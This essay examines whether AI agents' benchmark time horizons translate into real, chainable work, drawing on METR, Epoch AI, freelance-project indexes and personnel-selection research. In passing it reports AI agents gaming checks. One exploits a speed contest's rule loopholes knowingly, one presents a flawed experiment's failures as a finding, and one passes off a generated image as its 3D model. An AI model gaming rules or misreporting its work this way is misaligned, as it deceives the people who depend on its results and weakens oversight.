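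### Two research questions and two rejections

Unlike the training test, the research questions that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had no score to aim for. They took one central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model for analysing tables can detect that its data no longer resemble what it was trained on. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had spent months on these questions, and they graded the results.

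Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could start helper agents. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for experiments. People repaired a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice on the research.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One author called the choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

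Most of the agents' problems began early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected each within 14 hours based on small tests, and then decided to argue that no solution was possible. It had 110 hours left but did not change its approach again.

The agents could ask another copy of the model for reviews. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They had more than half of the model budget left when they finished, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the result.

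Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. It didn't produce an original contribution either.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the scores were not close to the threshold, and the agents' own reviewers had reached similar verdicts.

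### Why the results differ

The conditions under which agents worked may help explain why they could build a compiler but did not manage a research paper. The table compares those conditions and includes one more case, a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible, which *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes.

| Project | Exact goal | Automatic check | Earlier solution to learn from | Cheap retries | Result |
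|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Yes | Test suites and GCC | Yes | Yes | Works, with gaps |
| Browser | Mostly | Judge agent | Yes | Yes | "Kind of works" |
| MirrorCode | Yes | Exact tests | Yes | Yes | 56% solved at launch |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Proof checker | Disputed | Yes, with a huge budget | Solved |
| Image-model contest | Yes | Training time | Yes | Yes | 7.6% faster than the record |
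| New training method | A score to beat | Noisy score | No | No | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Two research questions | No | None, only reviews | No | Partly | Both rejected |

Having an earlier solution to imitate doesn't by itself explain the difference in results. Fable 5 had access to the SDPO paper and still fell short, while the Navier–Stokes agents had no finished proof to copy, though they may have drawn on Buckmaster's ideas.

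A score isn't enough either, as the two training projects show. In the contest, Fable found a real improvement that cut training time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had found none. Each run took about two seconds, so the organisers could rerun Fable's solution 200 times in minutes. In Epoch AI's test, each experiment used up part of a fixed computing allowance, and random variation could hide a small improvement or look like one. Many quick reruns can separate a real gain from luck, but they don't stop cheating. Fable also exploited loopholes in the contest's rules, some knowingly, and people had to regrade its work.

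A check is also more useful when it shows where the fault is. Carlini's 16 agents made no progress on the Linux kernel while the test showed only that something was wrong. They made progress again once it identified particular files. The reviews in the Kirgis experiment were like the original kernel test. They were right that the papers were not good enough, but they could not show which new experiment would make them good enough. Without an idea for that experiment, an agent gains little from another attempt.

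We can't tell from seven cases which condition matters most, because the conditions mostly occur together. Projects with a complete specification tend to have tests, and both tend to exist because somebody has already built the same thing. A cleaner experiment would take a project such as gotree and remove one condition at a time, for example by letting agents read the documentation but not run the original program.

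### How many attempts failed?

Part of the contrast could also come from what people choose to publish. A company that tries an ambitious project and fails has little reason to announce the failure. Suppose agents have a 10% chance of completing a certain kind of project. A company that tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success, and if it reports only its successes, agents will look far more reliable than they are.

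A test on 68 open mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős is a rare case in which the failures are public. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two in its official run, and five after repeated attempts that cost more than $220,000. The five solutions are only 7% of the list, though they would look impressive if announced alone. Most of the problems went unsolved even though each is stated exactly, so a clear goal doesn't guarantee success.

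Published research papers by AI have the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues note that it costs little to generate a paper, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that reviewers accept. In one case where the number is known, three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 went to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

Selective reporting is unlikely to explain the whole split. MirrorCode's list of programs was fixed, and Opus 4.7 still solved over half of them. Carlini reported the compiler's defects and the failures of earlier models. Companies would also be at least as keen to announce an agent's original research as a browser it had written, so selective reporting should inflate both kinds of result.

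One working compiler proves that agents can build a compiler, but someone planning a project needs to know how often similar projects fail. Nobody outside the companies can work that out for the compiler, the browser or the Navier–Stokes proof.

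## Why are benchmark tasks closer to work trials than to jobs?

In a work trial, a programmer applying for a job might get some unfamiliar code, a written goal and a day to reach it. According to the work-trial objection to chaining, a day-long benchmark task is much more like this trial than like a day in the job, and the same is probably true of week-long benchmark tasks. AI systems can pass the work trials for many jobs but can do far fewer of those jobs.

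### Two meanings of "week-long task"

If the objection is right, the argument for chaining uses "week-long task" in two senses. The term means a benchmark task in the evidence that AI systems can do such tasks, but a week of work on a real project in the claim that a year-long project divides into about fifty of them.

The chaining argument assumes that AI systems can do week-long tasks and that a year-long project is made up of them. A "week-long task" could mean a benchmark task or a real week of work, but neither meaning makes both assumptions plausible. If it means a benchmark task, the strongest systems can do about half of them, but nobody has shown that real projects divide into tasks of that kind. If it means a real week of work, a year-long project contains about fifty of them, but nobody has shown that AI systems can do them.

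Somebody can turn a real week of work into something like a benchmark task by writing a complete specification, gathering the files and building an automatic check. Carlini did much of this for the agents that wrote the C compiler. This preparation is real-world work too, but benchmark designers finish it before the AI starts. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an AI system could prepare its own tasks, which it would have to do to chain them into a complete project without help.

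Even if the objection is right, AI systems could still chain shorter tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a system can do real tasks only a tenth as long as the benchmark tasks it can do. A system with a 40-hour time horizon could then do four-hour real tasks, and a working year would take 500 of them instead of 50. By the time a system could do a real week of work, its measured horizon would be ten weeks. Chaining might well start to work at that point, but later than the measured horizon suggests.

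### What a trial predicts about a person

Personnel psychologists judge a hiring test by its validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. The coefficient is zero if scores don't predict performance at all and one if they predict it perfectly.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. In work sample tests, applicants do a simulated part of the job, such as repairing a series of faulty electric motors. These tests had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.54. The correlation was 0.51 for tests of general mental ability, 0.38 for unstructured interviews and 0.02 for handwriting analysis.

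More recent estimates are lower. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put work samples at 0.33 and ability tests at 0.31. Their main criticism was that earlier researchers had corrected far too generously for the fact that people who are hired vary less than people who apply, which makes a test look less predictive than it is. They argue that this overcorrection accounts for much of the fall for ability tests. It doesn't explain the fall for work samples, because Schmidt and Hunter had not applied the correction to them. For work samples, Sackett and colleagues used a newer collection of 54 studies, all but one of which tested current employees instead of applicants.

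If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on a test with a coefficient of 0.54 has a 68% chance of being in the top half on the job. With a coefficient of 0.33, the chance is 61%. Guessing would give 50%, so a work sample is better than guessing but still often wrong.

A week-long trial is longer than most work samples, but observing an applicant for longer doesn't guarantee a better prediction. Schmidt and Hunter reported a coefficient of only 0.44 for job tryouts, in which an employer hires people with little screening and decides after six to eight months whether to keep them. They noted that supervisors dislike firing people and tend to lower their standards to avoid it.

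### What a trial takes for granted

These coefficients describe how well a test ranks people, but they don't show that it covers everything the job requires. A good trial tests what varies between applicants, such as programming skill. Employers don't need to test whether a programmer can remember what a colleague said two days earlier, or notice when an instruction no longer makes sense, because nearly every applicant can. An AI system may be an excellent programmer and still lack some abilities that the employer took for granted.

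Professional exams have the same limitation. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam is a reasonable way to screen people who can already deal with a worried client or chase a missing document, but we learn much less when an AI system passes it, because the system may be unable to do either.

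Employers also expect new staff to learn. Schmidt and Hunter found that ability tests predict performance in job training (with a coefficient of 0.56), so employers who hire on ability also get people who learn the work faster. Most AI models do not change while they work on a project. An agent can save what it has learned in notes and files, but unlike a new employee, it doesn't become more skilled over its first six months.

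One reply is that abilities are correlated in AI systems, as they are in people, so a system that does well on one kind of task will probably do well on others. On benchmarks, the correlation is even stronger than in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared how much of the variation in test scores a single underlying factor can account for in each. The share was 90% for 19 AI models on five benchmarks, while in people it is typically 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

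But a strong correlation can arise for reasons that don't help us predict anything new. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Krakauer notes that later AI models are likewise better than earlier ones at almost everything, that models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that developers aim for high scores on known benchmarks. These three facts would make benchmark scores rise together whether or not the models were getting better at untested parts of a job.

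The pattern may not be stable either. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the single factor's share fell from 92% to 64% after models trained to reason at length appeared, although the second figure comes from only four models. Neither analysis made the comparison the objection is about, between benchmark scores and performance in jobs.

### One day in a benchmark and one day at work

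The table compares one of METR's eight-hour tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, with an invented workday for an engineer who maintains a similar tool at a trading firm.

| Feature | METR's task | The engineer's day |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Make the tool 30 times faster without changing what it does | A trader complains that results arrive too late, and the engineer has to find out why |
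| Prior context | The instructions and files are enough | The engineer knows that a similar rewrite failed last year |
| Other people | None | One colleague needs help for an hour, and another has to approve the change |
| Shared systems | Files that stay the same unless the worker changes them | Other people edit the same code, and a mistake could stop everyone's tests |
| Changing goals | None | After lunch, the firm decides to replace the tool next month, so a quick patch will do |
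| Scoring | A program calculates a score at the end | Colleagues find out over the following months whether they can rely on the result |

The left-hand column also describes a typical exercise for job applicants. Kwa and colleagues list most of these differences as limitations of their tasks, and add that few of the tasks penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. They also rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

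Most benchmarks, including METR's, don't involve dealing with other people. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched the tasks in agent benchmarks to a government catalogue of what people do in their jobs. It found that such interaction was largely absent from the benchmarks, though it is part of most jobs.

Missing context can make even a five-minute task hard to hand over. When METR first reported horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, which rarely take that long. AI models could already write fluent emails, but a reply about a possible job depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk, and a follow-up to a conversation about a project depends on what people said. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but access to everything people say in meetings would require recording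 the meetings, which raises obvious privacy problems.

Epoch AI applied the same point to chaining. If work could be divided without any loss, an AI system that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, since all work consists of seconds. It couldn't, because each second of work depends on what came before it. Being able to do every short piece is therefore not enough to finish a long project. Week-long pieces depend on each other less than one-second pieces do, so the comparison doesn't rule out chaining them.

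Benchmark tasks also end differently from real work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that work in a job is finished only when the next person can inspect it and use it. A correct figure with no record of its source may be useless to the colleague who has to verify it. That figure can still get full marks on a benchmark because nobody has to build on it, whereas in a chain of tasks the next agent does.

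### How long is a newcomer's week?

METR times people who are new to each task, so its task lengths reflect how long the work takes someone with little context. Kwa and colleagues define context as knowledge that experienced employees use but that isn't in the instructions and that most outside experts don't have. Someone who maintains a program may guess the cause of a fault from similar faults in the past, go straight to the right file and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A newcomer has to work these things out or do without them.

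The extra work lengthens the recorded times. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs have much more context. In 50 recordings that METR's staff watched, people doing the tasks spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

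Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of context on METR's own code. They took five recent issues, which are requests to fix or change something, and split one of them in two. The maintainers, who look after the code, resolved all six. METR reports contractor times for four:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Quality of contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1.0 |
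| Change how a calculation weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

The paper summarises the result as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. Over the four issues, contractors took 356 minutes and maintainers 35, about ten times as long. Maintainers also scored the quality of the work, giving 1.0 to work they could use as it stood and 0.25 to work that still needed changes. The contractor's 113 minutes therefore didn't produce a finished repair. The contractor on the divided issue also worked on a slightly different version of it.

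Three AI models from 2024 also attempted the issues, and their results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. On METR's curve, a five-minute task should have been easy for them and a 93-minute task hard. This is good evidence that a horizon refers to the time a task takes a newcomer. We should therefore expect a system with a week-long horizon to manage what a newcomer could do in a week, which may be much less than an experienced employee does.

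The contractors and the models struggled for different reasons, though. Contractors often didn't know the tools the code relied on, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the amount of surrounding code. The two groups may have found the same issues hard partly by coincidence, and the overlap could shrink with newer models.

It also matters whether lack of context multiplies the length of a task or adds a fixed amount to it. In the table, newcomers took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on every issue, including the one that took the maintainer four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed addition of about 80 minutes for finding one's way around, which would hardly matter on a 40-hour task. If newcomers instead always took 5 to 18 times longer, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a maintainer only about two to eight hours.

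Another of METR's checks suggests the same. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from public software projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR timed contractors on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, contractors took between two and three hours.

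Ten issues are too few to be conclusive, and all of them were short. A week's work usually involves more of a project than a five-minute repair does, so the time needed to catch up probably grows with the length of the task, though perhaps not in proportion. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute anything of value. METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average engineer, which shortens the recorded times and partly offsets the time spent catching up.

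Longer horizons could eventually solve the problem of context. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to complete their training around then. A system with a month-long horizon might also learn about a project on the job. This would help an agent that stays on the project, but in a chain that gives each week to a new agent, every agent would have to learn the project again, except where good notes can replace that learning.

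### How tasks get into a benchmark

A benchmark has to leave out much of ordinary work, even if its designer wants to copy it. A program has to be able to score the result of each METR task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for judgment. For the original study, METR also made sure that a person could complete every task from the instructions. An employer setting a work trial would do the same, since an impossible exercise reveals little about the applicants. In a job, however, people regularly spend days on something before finding out that it can't be done.

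An automatic test may also check less than the task asks for. Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In one, the agent has to write a program that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list, so a program that uploaded invented users would pass. Hua and colleagues found that work with altered data could pass every test in 13 of the 25 tasks.

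That audit shows what the tests would allow, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems take advantage of it. Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a system look worse than it is, for example when a test rejects a good answer. But if a company used such tests to check each task in a chain, invented data could pass unnoticed from one task to the next.

Training could widen the gap further, because AI companies also train their models extensively on tasks that a program can score. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR said it would have to build more realistic scorable tasks than the companies use for training to avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, which is hard. Practice on similar tasks is enough for this to matter, even if the benchmark tasks don't leak. The argument is convincing, but METR hasn't measured how much such practice adds to the horizon.

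METR also says in the same note that, like most benchmark designers, it mainly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. Tasks that seem likely to stay out of reach for ten years are less useful for tracking progress, so the suite may underrepresent whatever AI systems find hardest.

### Do other fields show the same trend?

Horizons have also grown quickly in other fields, which is the best evidence against dismissing the benchmarks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Results on METR's own tasks were near the middle of that range, so its choice of software work had not produced an unusual one.

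Horizons on tests of using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling around every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Many of these estimates are rough, because some benchmarks had no human timings and others published only an overall score.

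For chaining tasks, the differences between fields' horizons may matter more than their similar growth. A benchmark, like a work trial, usually tests one kind of work at a time, but a real week of work often mixes several. Suppose a system has a 40-hour horizon for writing code but only a 48-minute horizon, 50 times shorter, for operating ordinary office programs. If the week includes a two-hour job in those programs, the system will probably fail at it, however good its code is.

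A long time horizon in one field doesn't guarantee a long one in another. Epoch AI reports a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who worked there at the time, which suggests that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Those programs could only play chess, whereas today's models are far more general, and the calculation rests on a speculative link between playing strength and thinking time.

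Task length may even be a poor guide to difficulty for some real work. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of programming jobs that clients paid freelancers to do. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but METR reports that OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, a time horizon can't summarise it. One of the researchers behind the time horizon wrote in the January 2026 note that the reason for o1's result was still unclear.

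METR accepts much of the work-trial objection. In the comparison of fields, it says it expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, by an unknown amount. It also says it doesn't know whether real-world horizons are shorter by a constant factor or growing at a different rate.

If the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons is a constant factor, it only delays chaining. If real-world horizons were always ten times shorter than measured ones and doubled every 3.6 months, AI systems would be able to do a week of real work about 12 months after they could do a week-long benchmark task. If real-world horizons instead took twice as long to double as measured ones, the wait would be 24 months, and by then the gap would have grown from a factor of ten to a factor of 100.

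## How do AI agents fare when their work is judged as an employer would judge it?

An employer needs work that somebody can use, and work can pass a fixed set of tests without being usable. Since 2025, METR, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, another American research nonprofit, have had people judge what AI agents produce, often on tasks from real projects. Agents did much worse than their benchmark scores suggest, but their results are improving quickly.

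### Messier tasks

METR first looked for a gap within its own set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features, including mistakes that can't be undone, information the worker has to look for, and scoring rules that the instructions don't fully explain. They compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length, and found that each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to that prediction.

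That implies a success rate almost 40 points lower for the messiest task than for an average one of the same length. For work as messy as writing a good research paper, extending the line gives a drop of 47 to 96 points. The line must eventually flatten because success rates can't fall below zero, but it suggests that a model could fail at nearly all such work and still pass most benchmark tasks of the same length.

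Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because METR itself regards messier tasks as closer to real work.

The success rate on the messier tasks would have been more useful to an employer in early 2025. But some of those tasks may simply have been longer, and a single success rate doesn't show how fast models are improving. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign that progress was slower or had levelled off on the messier half. That offers some reassurance to anyone relying on the trend, though even these tasks were tidy compared with most jobs.

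Witkin distrusts the trend too. More than half of the study's tasks came from a collection where about a third of the tasks have public solutions, so models may have seen some of the answers in training. METR also paid hourly wages to the people it timed. It offered bonuses for success and for speed, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most people still had a reason to go slowly. If such problems affect long tasks more than short ones, they could change the slope of the trend as well as its level. Witkin doesn't estimate by how much. One reader replied that critics should predict exactly where the trend will fail, so others can check.

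### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Later in 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects for *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. The tasks took experienced developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' automatic tests 38% of the time, close to what METR's curve predicts for a model with a horizon of just under an hour. But when METR reviewed the same code by hand, it found none that the projects could merge into their own code without changes.

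The usual problems were too few tests, missing documentation, and code that was badly formatted or hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, a third of the time a developer took to do the whole task. A developer who repaired the attempts that passed and did the other tasks from scratch would save about a quarter of the total time, minus the time spent finding out which attempts were worth repairing.

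For METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues, written by AI models from between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers decide which pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, to merge into a project. The four reviewers said whether they would merge each solution and, if not, whether it failed to do its job, broke other code or was poorly written.

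The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose solutions were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. Models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

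Scores from the maintainers also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from the tests. METR considers this result only suggestive. If it is correct, the gap between benchmark and real performance was growing over that period, whereas the messiness study had found no clear difference in trend.

The models had one attempt at each issue and couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, so METR doesn't treat the rejections as proof of a basic limit on what the models can do. Some of the rejected code would need only a little tidying, but in a chain of tasks checked only by automatic tests, nobody would know to tidy it. SWE-bench's tests also come from people who had already fixed the issue, and an employer with a new problem wouldn't have them.

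### Paid freelance projects

Software projects are unusual in having automatic tests. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how well AI agents do a much wider range of paid work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

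An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges compare it with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

The table shows how the scores have risen. The July figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

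| Results published | Model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | 50 each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In just over a year, the best score rose from six projects to about 99, because models improved and the Center for AI Safety built a better harness for the July results. The new harness allowed up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The larger budget is still only a quarter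 of the average freelancer's fee, so clients have a reason to use these agents even if they often fail.

The July examples show how work can look finished and still fall short. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the room, but had made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures.

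An AI judge would probably have missed the fake picture, because finding it meant opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the 3.3% given by human judges. On two newer models, its pass rates were far too high. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

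People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge passed. That is far worse than the leaky check in the earlier arithmetic on chains, where about one in eleven accepted links was faulty. The critic in the harness was still useful, because finding some of the faults helps the worker improve. But a chain also needs a way to tell when the work is good enough to build on.

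Agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon doesn't describe this kind of work. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game while it runs.

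This makes the Index hard to compare with METR's results, except roughly. On METR's curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 60% of tasks that take a person 25 hours. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of roughly 40 hours, but it completed about 21% of the freelance projects. The stricter standard probably explains part of the difference, but much of it must come from the different fields of work, since METR's tasks involve no animation or interior design.

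For a year-long project, the average success rate may matter less than the mix of work. Suppose a company is making a video game, and its agents can do the programming but not the play-testing. Cutting that work into shorter tasks won't help, because the agents fail at short play-testing tasks too.

### Work that Epoch AI gives its own staff

Much office work lacks the complete brief that comes with a freelance project. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of Ho's job to AI. The AI failed at every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

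Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. It gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

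Epoch AI's staff graded the results against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch AI's graphics before designing one, but still included too much information.

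GPT-6 Astra's worst mistake came in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on the length of their output, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report had a conclusion would have missed the mistake.

Epoch AI repeated its tests in November on six models, two of them new. None met its standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so a company that chose between them by benchmark score would have missed a large difference in how useful they were. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

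A model can go from meeting 65% of requirements to meeting 82% without completing any more tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. It would complete about 1% of tasks if it met each requirement 65% of the time, and about 14% if it met each one 82% of the time. To complete half, it would have to meet each one 93% of the time. If real tasks behave like this, Epoch AI could keep finding that models complete almost none of its tasks, and then within a few model releases find that they complete most of them.

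But the missed items may not be spread at random. Hong and colleagues warn that the points may come from the easier items, and that earning 65% of the points doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation. A model might always suggest good research directions but never turn one into a workable experiment. Its average could then rise to 90% while it still failed every task on the same item.

Models failed every task partly because of which tasks Epoch AI kept, too. It had removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates making such charts in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing all the remaining ones, no matter how much of its work they take over.

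These few tasks come from a single research organisation, whose staff set the standard. A perfect score is what Epoch AI expects of people, though people presumably miss an item now and then. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human solutions that their own projects had merged, so an employer's written standard can be stricter than what it accepts in practice.

### Work that calls for judgment

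METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that are even harder to score. In one, a model had to design a new way of evaluating AI systems. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year before it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still found none of Opus 5.5's designs useful, so the bar was evidently lower than the standard they would want for their own research.

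It is hard to forecast from this when a model will produce a design that METR wants to use. Faisal notes that there are only a few tasks of this kind, and quotes Matt Putz of METR saying they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Task length doesn't help much with the forecast either, because a researcher might write down an idea for an evaluation in a day, but it can take years of experience to know which ideas are worth spending a day on.

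METR had found a similar weakness before, when it set agents eight open-ended challenges ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents were significantly weaker where a challenge required strategic judgment, stealth or a good model of what an opponent would do. The report also found that agents could rebuild complex programs, a job that would take people weeks, so a long horizon on that kind of task didn't carry over to challenges that required those skills.

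One likely reason is that developers can train models by rewarding answers that a program has checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. Developers can't easily reward good research ideas, because it may take months to find out which ones were good.

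### Would better instructions or more review help?

An agent's work can disappoint an employer because nobody told the agent about a requirement, because it lacked context about the situation, or because it made a bad decision whose effects would take a long time to show. The studies rarely separate these causes, but better instructions and human review affect each one differently.

Unstated requirements are the easiest to deal with, at least in software. Developers can write down a project's rules on formatting, tests and documentation once for every later agent to read, and a program can enforce some of them. This should prevent many of the faults METR found in 2025, when the agent's code often worked but didn't meet the project's other standards.

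Other requirements are hard to write down, because people notice them only when they aren't met. The client who wanted a ring wouldn't have thought to ask for carefully shaped prongs. Epoch AI gave the models many examples of its graphics, but Fable 5.1 didn't work out from them that a chart should be simple. Human review helps more than instructions here, because it is much easier to see that a chart is cluttered than to define clutter in advance.

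That review takes time, which adds up over a chain. If a person needed a third as long to finish each piece as to do it alone, which is METR's figure for the 2025 code that passed its tests, fifty week-long pieces would need about 17 weeks of human work. A company might be delighted with that, but the system would not be completing year-long projects unaided. The figure comes from models that are now old and tasks of about an hour, so the share for a week of work in late 2026 could be much lower or higher.

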